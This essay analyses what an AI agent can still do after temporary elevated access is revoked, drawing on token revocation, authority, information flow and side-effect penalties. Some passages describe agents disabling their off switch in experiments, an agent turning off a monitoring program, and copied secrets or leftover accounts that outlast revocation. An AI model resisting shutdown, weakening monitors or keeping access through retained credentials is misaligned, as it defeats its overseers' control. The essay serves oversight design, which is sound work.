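# What an AI agent keeps after temporary elevated access is revoked

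## What temporary elevation grants and what revocation withdraws

Temporary elevation gives an account extra permissions on a computer system for a limited time or a single task. A permission is something the system's rules currently allow the account to do directly, such as reading a file or restarting a server. Revocation withdraws the extra permissions, either because an administrator orders it or because a time limit runs out. Companies have long done this with human staff. For example, an engineer who normally cannot touch the payroll database gets access for an afternoon to repair it and loses that access in the evening.

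AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses the steps toward a goal and carries them out through other software, can also be given temporary elevated access. A natural candidate is an agent that protects systems against attackers, called a defender agent below, because during an attack it may need rights that nobody would want it to hold on an ordinary day. Revocation stops the agent from using those rights again, but does not by itself undo anything the agent read, copied, created or changed while it had them. The agent's retained gain is whatever it can bring about after revocation that it could not have brought about without the elevation.

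### How a system decides whether to allow an action

Computer systems attach permissions to accounts, and an account can stand for a person or a program. In the oldest arrangement, each file has a list of the accounts that may use it. In the usual example, given by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Alice edits the access control list of her file so that Bob can read it but not write to it. These lists become hard to manage across hundreds of machines, so administrators bundle permissions into roles, such as "database administrator", and assign accounts to them. To elevate an account, an administrator typically adds it to a more powerful role or lets it take on that role for a while.

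The system also needs some assurance that a request really comes from the account it names. That is the job of a credential: a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, set out the typical sequence, which is much the same for human and non-human users:

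1. A client program asks a server for something protected.
2. The server refers the request to an identity provider, a central service that checks who is asking.
3. The identity provider checks the user's credentials and issues a token. This is a short, digitally signed record with the name of the issuer, the account, the service that should accept it, and the times between which it is valid.
4. The client presents the token. The server verifies the signature, consults its access policy, and lets the request through.

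The client can then keep presenting the same token without logging in again, and this period of access is called a session. In a stateful design, a central server records every live session and applications query that record, so an administrator can end a session by changing one entry. In a stateless design, the token itself contains everything the application needs, so the application doesn't query a central server. Stateless designs cope better with very large volumes of automated requests, which agents tend to produce, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that tokens already in circulation are hard to revoke.

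### What happens at expiry and at revocation

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* calls the arrangement of permissions at a given instant the system's protection state. Revocation changes that state so that the system denies requests it used to allow from the agent's account. This change is easy to make but harder to put into effect everywhere.

Expiry is the simplest way to end access, because the credential already contains its end time. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, a role's temporary credentials last one hour by default, and a customer can raise that to 12. AWS also lets customers give outside product providers access to their accounts. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes sessions for this that end automatically after an approved duration but can be ended sooner.

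Ending access early takes more work. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, a user's program typically holds two tokens. The access token opens a particular resource and lasts an hour by default. The refresh token gets the program a new access token when the old one expires, provided the account is still in good standing. To remove a user's access, an administrator disables the account, revokes the refresh tokens and disables the user's devices. This prevents the program from getting new access tokens, but the one it already has works until it expires. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, states that administrators cannot revoke these access tokens. Microsoft offers a partial remedy, continuous access evaluation, which cuts off tokens in near real time, but only in applications built to support it. Some applications also issue their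 own session tokens, which Entra ID cannot directly revoke.

AWS works differently. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, when an administrator revokes a role's sessions, the platform attaches a rule to the role that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before a set time. The platform sets that time about 30 seconds in the future to allow the rule to spread. This stops live sessions quickly, but it shuts out every current user of the role, including those who have done nothing wrong. The rule does not apply to anyone who takes on the role again afterwards, so the administrator must separately remove the right to do so. It also has no effect on requests signed with a user's long-term credentials.

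A delay of an hour matters more when the account belongs to a program. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates a sales agent that performs 100 operations per time step and whose credential is revoked at step zero. If the credential keeps working until it expires after 60 steps, the agent completes 6,000 unauthorized operations. Periodic rechecking reduces that to 2,400, a revocation notice that takes five steps to cross the network reduces it to 500, and requiring revalidation after every 50 operations reduces it to 50. These results mostly come from multiplying speed by delay, so they aren't evidence about any deployed system. They do show why an operation limit is better than a time limit for a fast agent, since it allows the same number of operations regardless of the agent's speed.

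Changing the protection state also has no effect on a program that doesn't check it again. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns about software that checks permissions once at startup and then relies on the stored result.

Even when a token is revoked promptly, other tokens obtained with it can remain valid. Programs often exchange one token for another, and *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that the internet standard for such exchanges does not require any lasting link between the two. Whether revoking the first token also revokes the second depends on the product. Vault, a widely used credential store, normally revokes a token's "children" along with it, but not "orphan" tokens, which have no parent.

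Revoking an agent's access, cancelling its task and ending its process are different ways to stop it, and they are easy to confuse. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case where a controller cancels a task, revokes the token that started it, and observes the local process exit. All three steps succeed, but a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message from the task, and a remote worker then acts on it. The steps confirm that one token is dead, one process has ended, and some endpoint received a cancellation, but they don't confirm that the work has stopped.

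### The parts of an AI agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), a set of tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems the agent can reach. The agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. The effects of revocation are easier to see if we divide the agent slightly differently, into model weights, context, stored memory, tools and credentials.

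The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold the model's general knowledge. In an ordinary deployment, they stay fixed while the agent works. The context is the text the model has in front of it during the current run. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains how it grows. The model requests a tool, and the surrounding software intercepts the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the context, from which the model continues. So when an agent opens a configuration file, the text the tool returns enters the context, and the model can use it at every later step of the run for as long as it stays there.

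According to *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), an agent loses the observations and tool outputs in its context when a session ends, and the model has no built-in way to recover them. Developers therefore add a stored memory, which in the systems Zhang and colleagues describe consists largely of ordinary files in the project folder or a shared location. These include written instructions, copies of files the agent has read, intermediate results and old tool outputs, and the agent often rereads them in later sessions. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) likewise distinguishes between knowledge in the weights, data that belongs to one session, and external data that persists.

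Tools are the programs through which the agent acts, and credentials are the keys and tokens that make other systems accept its requests.

Revocation acts on the credentials, or on the rules that systems apply to them. It affects the tools indirectly, since a program for restarting servers is still installed but the servers refuse its requests. The weights, the context and the stored memory stay as they were. This is harmless for the weights, which took in nothing from the emergency (unless somebody later trains a model on the records). The context disappears if someone ends the run, but revoking a permission doesn't end the run, and a defender agent has an ordinary job to go back to, so its operators may well leave it running. The stored memory stays until someone finds and deletes it. Microsoft describes the equivalent problem with departing employees. An administrator can order a remote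 wipe of a laptop, but a laptop that is offline never receives the order and keeps its local data.

### A six-hour emergency

Organizations may want agents to analyze security information and then recommend or take action, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). They rate the risk of this use as elevated because the data is so sensitive. They also ask how to apply least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the permissions its job requires, to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Bucci and colleagues think the prediction is impossible for agents built on language models, since such an agent works out how to do its task while doing it. An intrusion makes it even harder to set permissions in advance, because at the start nobody knows which machines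 the attacker has reached or which ones will need repair.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise never granting an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk tasks. That advice rules out giving a company's defender agent broad rights permanently and, read literally, rules out an emergency grant too. A company in this position could instead have a person approve each step, but then the defense can act only as fast as that person, and Bucci and colleagues expect people who face many such requests to start approving them without much thought. Broad rights for a few hours look like a reasonable compromise, but how reasonable depends partly on how much of the grant ends when the hours are up.

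Take a hypothetical company whose defender agent normally only reads alerts. During an intrusion, the company gives the agent administrator rights over 400 servers for six hours. In that time the agent does the following:

- It reads configuration files and 60 stored secrets, which are passwords and keys that programs on the servers use to log in to other systems.
- It copies logs to its own workspace.
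- It creates two service accounts, meaning accounts for programs rather than people.
- It starts a recurring scan.
- It writes to the security team of one of the company's suppliers.
- It patches 350 of the servers and takes one database offline.

At the end of the sixth hour the company revokes the agent's rights.

Suppose the revocation works perfectly. No elevated token remains valid, no application relies on a cached permission check, and all 400 servers reject the agent's own credentials from the start of the seventh hour. The agent's account can once again only read alerts.

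The effect of the grant is the difference between the seventh hour as it happened and the seventh hour as it would have been if the same intrusion had occurred but the company had never elevated the agent's access. Comparing the seventh hour with the hour before the emergency would also count changes that the intrusion would have caused anyway. Without the grant, staff would have patched some of those servers by hand, more slowly, and the attacker might still have brought the database down.

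## Permission, authority and capability

In the seventh hour, the defender agent's account has the same permissions it would have had if the company had never elevated it. Anything the agent gained and kept must therefore lie outside those permissions, perhaps in what other programs will now do at its request or in what it now knows. In computer security, "authority" means what an agent can do through other programs. Capability is a broader notion that also covers what the agent knows.

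### Permission and authority

Permissions cover only direct access. Miller and Shapiro contrast them with authority, which is everything a program can cause to happen, directly or through other programs that act on its requests.

Suppose an agent cannot open a customer database, and its only permission is to send requests to a service that updates it. When the agent sends a customer's new phone number, the service uses its own permission to write the number to the database, so the agent has the authority to change phone numbers. Alan Karp gives a similar example in a mailing-list discussion that Nicol (2026) started under the title *Permity*. Karp adds that a caller's authority changes when the service's behavior changes, even if the caller's permissions stay the same.

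Suppose the company makes the agent an administrator for an afternoon, and the agent changes a setting so that the service accepts bank details as well as phone numbers. In the evening the company revokes the administrator rights. The access lists are now the same as they were in the morning, but the agent can change bank details, which it couldn't do before.

Authority can also end while permissions stay the same. Miller and Shapiro describe a pattern from 1974 in which Alice wants to lend Bob access to a program called Carol. She gives Bob access to a forwarder, which passes his messages on to Carol until Alice switches it off. After that, Bob still has permission to use the forwarder, but he can no longer affect Carol. Bob would never have appeared on a list of everyone with permission to use Carol.

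### Bounds on future authority

It is easy to look up an agent's permissions at a given moment, but harder to work out what it might later become able to cause. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), distinguishes several bounds on what an agent can come to cause, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions for them. One distinction is between current access, which an agent has now, and eventual access, which it will come to have. The other is between topological and behavioral bounds. A topological bound uses only the map of which programs may contact which others, and assumes that any program might do anything its permissions allow. A behavioral bound also accounts for what some of those programs actually do.

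For authority, Miller gives the relation

$$\text{eventual authority} \subseteq \text{behavioral bound} \subseteq \text{topological bound}$$

In the database example, the topological bound covers every field in the database, because the agent can contact the service and the service can write to every field. An engineer who reads the service's code and sees that it accepts only phone numbers can narrow the bound to phone numbers. Eventual authority is intractable to compute, since it depends on how all the programs involved will behave. Both bounds are safe, meaning that they include everything the agent could do, but the topological bound leads people to reject many harmless arrangements.

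Administrator rights weaken the behavioral bound, because it holds only while the code has not changed since the engineer read it. After the six-hour emergency, the company can no longer rely on earlier inspections of any program the agent could have modified. It has to inspect those programs again or use the topological bound, which covers a great deal for an administrator of 400 servers.

### Two meanings of "capability"

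In computer security, a capability is a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. A program cannot forge a capability. It can get one only by creating the object, by starting out with the reference, or by receiving it from a program that already has it. The full term, object capability, avoids confusion with the common AI meaning of capability, which is something a system can do.

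Writers on AI agents use "capability" to mean either a grant of access or a skill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that agents carry capabilities that specify a resource, the allowed operation, an expiry date and whether the holder may pass them on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that has "a certain capability and the associated permissions" to act on it, which treats the capability as a skill separate from permission.

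An experiment in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows how much the two meanings can differ. It tested PORTICO, a monitor that gives a coding agent a temporary handle on a resource for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a handle after that part of the task ended, while an otherwise equivalent system without revocation permitted all ten. This kind of revocation works well on capabilities in the security sense, but not on what the agent learned through the handle.

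Capability here means what an agent can bring about, with or without permission. One of the 60 secrets that the defender agent read might be the billing program's password. The agent could then log in as that program, even though its own account has no permission to use the billing system, because the system accepts anyone who presents the password. Miller's model treats such data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", meaning that a program that can work out a number, even somebody's private key, has it. An agent can also have permission without capability, for example if it is allowed to repair a database but doesn't know how.

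### Whether a right can leak

After revoking the agent's rights, the company may want to know whether the agent could ever regain them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every access-control system.

Their model is a table with a row for each account and a column for each object, and each cell lists the account's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs a short series of operations, such as adding or deleting a right or creating a new account. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another account the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands could add it to a cell that did not already contain it.

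The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each account represents one cell of the tape, and a right called "own" links each account to the next. Rights that an account has over itself represent the symbol in its cell and the machine's current state. Each rule of the machine has a matching command that changes these rights as the machine would rewrite its tape. When the machine moves past the end of the used tape, a command creates another account. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

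The original proof is about whether a right can appear anywhere new, but the company cares about one particular agent. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in its argument about leaks involving a particular object. They then proved that the narrower question of whether a particular account can obtain a particular right over a particular object is also undecidable.

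Harrison and colleagues stress that the theorem rules out only a general method, and that people can still prove individual systems safe. The theorem also depends on fairly rich commands. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide whether a system is safe, though they concede that such systems are unrealistic. If no command can create accounts or objects, an algorithm also exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the system. Some practical designs are much easier to check. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter from a security textbook, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in the same year, which can be checked in time proportional to its size.

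So the company may well be able to get an answer. Suppose only two named administrators can grant rights over the payroll database. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted accounts from the table before testing it, since those accounts could obviously pass the right on. If none of the remaining commands can give anyone rights over payroll, the agent cannot regain them unless an administrator grants them. But this answer covers only permissions. In another of Karp's examples, only an administrator and a web server have permission to read the file containing a home page. Anyone who visits the page still sees the file's contents, because the web server displays them.

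Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict in every case whether an agent combining a language model with a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context and running time have fixed limits, the question becomes decidable but is still PSPACE-complete. They also show that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. An assessor therefore cannot, in general, list all of an agent's capabilities after revocation, and has to choose particular outcomes and estimate how likely the agent is to achieve them.

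### Measuring what an agent can reach

Research on side effects offers a way to quantify such changes, though it began with a different problem. An agent that earns reward for crossing a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the agent's reward a penalty that depends on how far the current state of the world, $s_t$, deviates from a baseline state, $s'_t$.

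Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, starts from how easily the agent can get from one state $x$ to another state $y$:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If it is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. For each state $y$, the loss of reachability compares the current state with the baseline, and a state that has become easier to reach counts as zero:

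$$\text{loss}(y)=\max\{0,\;R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y)\}$$

The penalty is the average of these losses over all states.

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it raises the penalty. Breaking a hundred vases raises it further.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize this from states to goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, each of which scores the agent's success at some goal other than its task. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ compares the agent's prospects after that action with its prospects after doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

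$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total score, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and acted optimally from then on. The agent then maximizes

$$\text{task reward}-\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

where Scale is the sum of the agent's prospects on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent should be. In small grid worlds, just five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner for good. The explanation that Turner and colleagues offer is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others.

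Relative reachability as defined above counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation also counts gains. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue most goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch when the baseline was a world in which the agent did nothing. Agents penalized for any change mostly left the switch alone.

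### A definition of retained gain

Retained gain needs the opposite of relative reachability, because it concerns what the agent can newly do. Choose a set of outcomes $g$, such as "log in to the billing system" or "restart server 212 without approval". Let $C_g(s)$ be the probability that the agent would bring about $g$ within some fixed period, say a day, if it started from state $s$ and tried. The state includes the agent's context and stored memory along with the servers, accounts and people around it. The retained gain at time $t$ after revocation is then

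$$G(t)=\sum_g w_g\,\max\big(C_g(s_t)-C_g(s'_t),\,0\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the state at the same moment if the company had never elevated the agent, and the weight $w_g$ expresses how much the assessor cares about outcome $g$. Taking the maximum separately for each outcome prevents a loss in one place from canceling a gain in another. A positive $G$ isn't necessarily bad, since the company may be glad that its agent now knows which servers are fragile.

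$C_g$ measures what this agent would achieve with what it knows, whereas the two earlier measures assume that the agent follows the best possible policy. For any password, there is a policy that types exactly that password, even if the agent has never seen it. A measure based on the best possible policy would therefore put the gain from reading a secret at zero. $C_g$ includes that gain. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, reading it raises the agent's chance of success from $2^{-128}$ per guess to almost 1.

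The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either measure took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state would be unreachable once the diner ate it. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agents left the sushi alone.

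A before-and-after comparison of the defender agent goes wrong in both directions. Suppose that three things happened during the six hours:

- The agent copied the billing password.
- The ordinary alert feed carried a description of the attacker's malware.
- Staff cut off all ordinary accounts from the finance network, but missed one of the two service accounts that the agent had created.

In the table, 1 means that the agent can bring about the outcome and 0 means that it cannot.

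| Outcome | Before the emergency | After, with the grant | After, without the grant | Before-and-after change | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to billing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recognize the malware | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Read alerts from the finance network | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns both add up to 2, but they match only in the billing row. The before-and-after comparison counts knowledge that the agent would have picked up anyway as an effect of the grant, and it omits the access to the finance network that the agent would have lost without the grant.

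Krakovna and colleagues prefer a baseline that starts afresh at every step and compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. They want to avoid what they call offsetting, where an agent earns a reward for saving a vase and then breaks it because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A stepwise baseline doesn't suit retained gain, because by the second hour it would already include the secrets copied in the first, so the baseline has to branch off when the grant begins. Offsetting is also desirable in an audit, since deleting the copied secrets ought to lower the score. It would become a problem if someone trained the agent to keep $G$ low, because the agent might then take down a server that it had rescued and could still use.

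An assessor should also calculate $G$ for several times after revocation, because a single measurement right after revocation can miss later effects. Turner and colleagues found that their penalty barely discouraged an agent from disabling its off switch, because the agent could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch at the next. With the discount factor in their experiments, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. Similarly, the defender agent's recurring scan may produce nothing useful in the seventh hour and a complete map of the network a week later.

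Nobody can observe $s'_t$ directly, but the company could estimate the difference by running the same simulated intrusion many times, with and without the grant, and then asking the agent to attempt each outcome. These tests may understate what the agent can do, because it might fail for lack of a good prompt. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their exact measure is intractable beyond grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) avoids a similar difficulty by replacing the $Q$ values in attainable utility preservation with arbitrary scoring functions, and success rates in tests could serve as those functions here. Random goals probably wouldn't work as well as they did for Turner and colleagues, because a copied password affects only outcomes that involve one system, and the assessor has to know enough to include them.

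### Hard cases

When the company replaces a key that the agent copied, the agent keeps its copy but can no longer log in with it. While the key worked, $C_g$ for logging in was close to 1 in the actual world and close to 0 in the baseline. After the replacement, it is close to 0 in both, so the retained gain from the key has ended, even though the agent's files are unchanged. This assumes that the key only allowed logging in. If the agent used it to create another account, that account is a separate gain. If the key also decrypts files that the agent copied, the agent can still read them after the company replaces the key on the server.

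An agent can retain a gain solely because others have become weaker. Suppose that the agent turned off a monitoring program during the emergency and nobody has turned it back on. The agent has no new knowledge or tools, but security staff no longer notice and stop unapproved restarts within a minute, as they used to. If $g$ is "keep server 212 offline for an hour", $C_g$ has risen, because it depends on how other people and programs would respond. The change therefore counts as retained gain. The outage of the database that the agent took offline harms the company, but if it doesn't let the agent do anything more, it adds nothing to $G$. Relative reachability would register that loss if it were calculated for the company's staff instead of the agent.

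An agent may use a skill for the first time during temporary access even though it already had that skill. Suppose that it first repairs a damaged database index during the emergency. If the same model could have done so the day before, $C_g$ is equal in both worlds and the retained gain is zero, even if its operators conclude that the grant taught it to repair indexes. The operators have learned something about the agent and may reasonably change what they allow it to do, but revocation could never have removed the skill. If the agent saved notes that raise its chance of success on the next repair from 0.7 to 0.9, the gain is 0.2 before weighting. The gain is much larger if the agent had the skill but lacked a necessary fact, such as the layout of the company's own database, and learned it while it had access.

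## Learned information and copied data

After revocation, the defender agent can no longer read the configuration files or the 60 stored secrets, but it can still use what it read in them. Researchers in information-flow security, which studies how secrets spread through programs, have worked out how ending read access affects an observer's knowledge.

### Knowledge as a set of possibilities

In this field, an observer's knowledge is the set of secrets still compatible with everything the observer has seen. A smaller set means more knowledge. In the notation of van Delft, Hunt and Sands (2015), in *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies*, slightly simplified, an observer who has seen the outputs $t$ has the knowledge

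$$K(t)=\{s : \text{the system could have produced } t \text{ if it had started in state } s\}$$

A further output $v$ can rule states out but can never bring one back, so for an observer who remembers everything, $K(t\cdot v)\subseteq K(t)$.

Suppose the company keeps its master backup on one of 16 servers, and the agent doesn't know which. During the emergency, it reads that the backup server runs Linux and is in the second rack, which holds servers 9 to 16. In that rack, only servers 9, 10, 12 and 15 run Linux. The company then revokes the agent's access just before the agent would have opened a file that names the server. This prevents the agent from identifying the exact server, but the agent still knows that the backup is on one of those four.

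A week later, the ordinary alert feed lists servers 12 and 15 as out of service since last year. The agent is allowed to read that feed with or without the grant.

| Moment | Possible servers, with the grant | Possible servers, without the grant | Difference in the chance of naming the right server in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emergency | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| At revocation | 4 | 16 | 0.19 |
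| After the alert | 2 | 14 | 0.43 |

The retained gain for this one outcome, shown in the last column, more than doubles after revocation, even though the agent received only information it was entitled to see. Revocation cuts off one source, but the agent can still combine what it learned there with facts it later gets from other sources.

In an example from Ahmadian and Balliu's *Dynamic Policies Revisited* (2022), a program shows Eve the average of Alice's and Bob's salaries. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve Bob's salary. If the average is 60,000 and Bob earns 50,000, Eve can now work out that Alice earns 70,000, even though the program never displayed Alice's salary.

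### Policies that change over time

A natural rule for a secure system, that an observer must never know more than the current policy allows, works only if permissions are never revoked. Ahmadian and Balliu give the example of Alice, who subscribes to a streaming service, watches a film, and lets the subscription lapse. When she tries to play the film again, she gets a notice that she has no subscription. Her knowledge of the film then breaks the rule, because the policy no longer allows it. Any system would break the rule as soon as someone revokes a permission that somebody has used.

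Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, proposed judging the change in knowledge instead of the total. Let $P$ be the set of states that the observer, under the policy now in force, must not be able to tell apart from the true one. Their condition is

$$K(t\cdot v)\supseteq K(t)\cap P$$

Under a complete ban, $P$ contains every state, so the next output must not shrink the observer's set at all. A permissive policy makes $P$ small and allows the output to reveal a lot. Whatever the observer learned earlier is already in $K(t)$ and does not count as a violation by the system.

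Askarov and Chong noticed that the condition has an awkward consequence. If the service keeps playing the film after the subscription ends, Alice learns nothing new, so the condition still holds. They therefore made the observer's memory part of the definition. Someone who has forgotten the film learns it again from the second showing, so for that person the service violates the policy. A program can be secure against an observer with perfect recall but insecure against one who remembers less. This is surprising because protection against the strongest attacker normally covers weaker ones too.

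A company is safer if it assumes the agent remembers everything when estimating what the agent already knows, and nothing when deciding what the agent may see from now on. Suppose the company ends the defender agent's run and deletes its notes, so the agent no longer has the billing password. If a log in the agent's ordinary feed later displays that password, the agent has it again. A reviewer who assumes the agent remembers everything would miss this leak.

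Askarov and Chong did not settle which forgetful observers a system should be secure against, and *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) suggests that this could itself be a matter of policy. Under the original definition, requiring security against all of them rules out harmless programs. Van Delft and colleagues give the example of a program that sends a secret bit while that is permitted, and then, after revocation, always sends the number 2. Suppose an observer's memory after seeing a 0 is exactly as it was before it saw anything, so it can't tell whether the first message has come. When the 2 arrives, the observer can work out that the first message did come, and that it was a 0, because a 1 would have changed its memory. It therefore learns the secret after revocation, even though the program sends the 2 whatever the secret is. Van Delft and colleagues remove such cases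 by assuming that every observer knows how many messages there have been so far. They can then require security against all observers, but their definition ignores anything that the number of messages alone reveals.

Ahmadian and Balliu instead fault the policy change. They call it "inconsistent" to revoke access to something that an observer with perfect recall already knows, and they argue that the system should reject such a change. A company can hardly refuse to revoke an agent's rights on those grounds. Still, no change of permissions can stop the agent from knowing a billing password it has already learned. Somebody has to replace the password or make the agent forget it.

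Showing someone the same information again after their permission ends is not always a breach. In *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015) compare two cases. If the US National Security Agency has released a file to the military, sending it again after the permission ends arguably does no harm. But a reader whose magazine subscription has run out should not be able to download an old issue again, even if they have a copy at home. They conclude that designers have to decide which kind of release they mean before they choose a definition of security.

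### Letting past reading limit future access

If the agent can't unlearn what it has read, the company can at least consider that information when deciding what the agent may access next. Financial firms have long had to do this with people. For example, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise a competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned the practice into a model for computer systems.

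"The Chinese Wall Security Policy" (Brewer and Nash, 1989) groups files by company, and companies into classes of competitors. A new analyst may open any company's files. If she opens Oil Company A's, she may still open those of Bank A, which is in a different class, but the system will refuse her Oil Company B's. If she had opened Oil Company B's files first, it would refuse her Oil Company A's. To apply the rule, the system keeps a table of users and files and marks a cell whenever a user opens a file. The marks stay because the analyst can't undo having read a file.

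Current permissions are no substitute for this table. Brewer and Nash imagine a manager who wants one analyst to take over the files of a colleague who has fallen ill. Whether that is safe depends on what the analyst has already opened, and a conventional clearance system doesn't record that. The company has the same problem with the defender agent. An administrator who checks only the agent's current permissions won't see that it has read the billing password, and might connect it to the billing network for an unrelated job.

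The model also restricts writing. If an analyst could read Oil Company A's plans and paste them into Bank A's file, a colleague allowed to read Bank A and Oil Company B would have the secrets of both oil companies. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to one company's files only if the user can't read another company's confidential data. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) points out that under this rule a user can get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler's modified version relaxes the rule and builds more walls instead. The original rule would be close to unworkable for a defender agent, whose job is to repair things, because an agent that had read confidential data from two walled-off systems couldn't repair either one.

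Brewer and Nash prove that a firm that uses these walls needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class of competitors. A company that wanted the same separation between payroll, billing and customer records would need three defender agents, and those agents could not share a stored memory. Brewer and Nash apply the rule to the person rather than the program, because otherwise an analyst could read two competitors' files by opening each in a different program. For the same reason, two sessions that read the same notes should count as one reader.

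A finer version of the idea estimates what someone has already worked out. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that keeps a running model of what a person querying a database believes, and uses it to decide whether to answer the next query. In the backup example, such a system could refuse any answer that narrowed the possibilities to fewer than four servers. Like the Chinese Wall, it can only account for information it has a record of the agent receiving. If a supplier emails the agent a network diagram, for example, no cell in the table changes.

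### Copies inside and outside the owner's systems

An agent's context can hold a password, which takes up one line, but not a million customer records. If the agent copied the customer database to its workspace and the company deletes that copy, the agent loses nearly everything it gained from copying it. For large amounts of data, where the copies are stored therefore matters more than what the agent remembers.

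Some copies are in the agent's context and stored memory, and later training may also put the information in the model's weights. Whether anyone can remove it from these places is a separate question. Other copies are elsewhere in the company's systems. The logs that the agent copied are in its workspace, last night's backup may contain that workspace, and monitoring software may have recorded every file that the agent's tools returned. Deleting the agent's notes doesn't remove these copies, but the company controls them and can search for them.

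Ching and Zhang (2026), in *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy*, distinguish between revoking access and erasing information. In their example of revocation, Alice returns a library book and can't open it again, but keeps the notes she took. Their example of erasure is a shop that takes a customer's credit card number. Once the payment is complete, neither the number nor any copy of it may remain usable in the system. They extended the Rust programming language with labels for both kinds of rule. A programmer marks the card number, and the checker rejects any program that could release the number, or something computed from it, after the payment. They proved that every program that passes the check obeys its rule.

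That is a much stronger guarantee than revocation gives, but it applies only to software written with these labels, and it doesn't cover copies that have left the system. The defender agent wrote to a supplier's security team during the emergency. If it attached a network diagram, the diagram is now in the supplier's mail system and probably in its backups. The company can ask the supplier to delete the diagram, and may have a contract that requires this, but can't check for itself that it's gone. If the company rents its model from an outside provider, the same applies to any text the provider keeps.

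A copy held outside the company can also undo a deletion. If the company wipes everything the agent knew about the network, the agent could still ask the supplier to send the diagram back, and the supplier, with no reason to be suspicious, might do it. The wipe would then have removed less of the retained gain than the company thinks.

### Making the information lose its value

Another remedy is to make the agent's knowledge out of date. In the backup example, the company could move the backup to a server chosen at random from the 14 still in service. The agent would still know the old location, but the backup could again be on any of the 14. Replacing a password likewise makes a copy of the old one useless.

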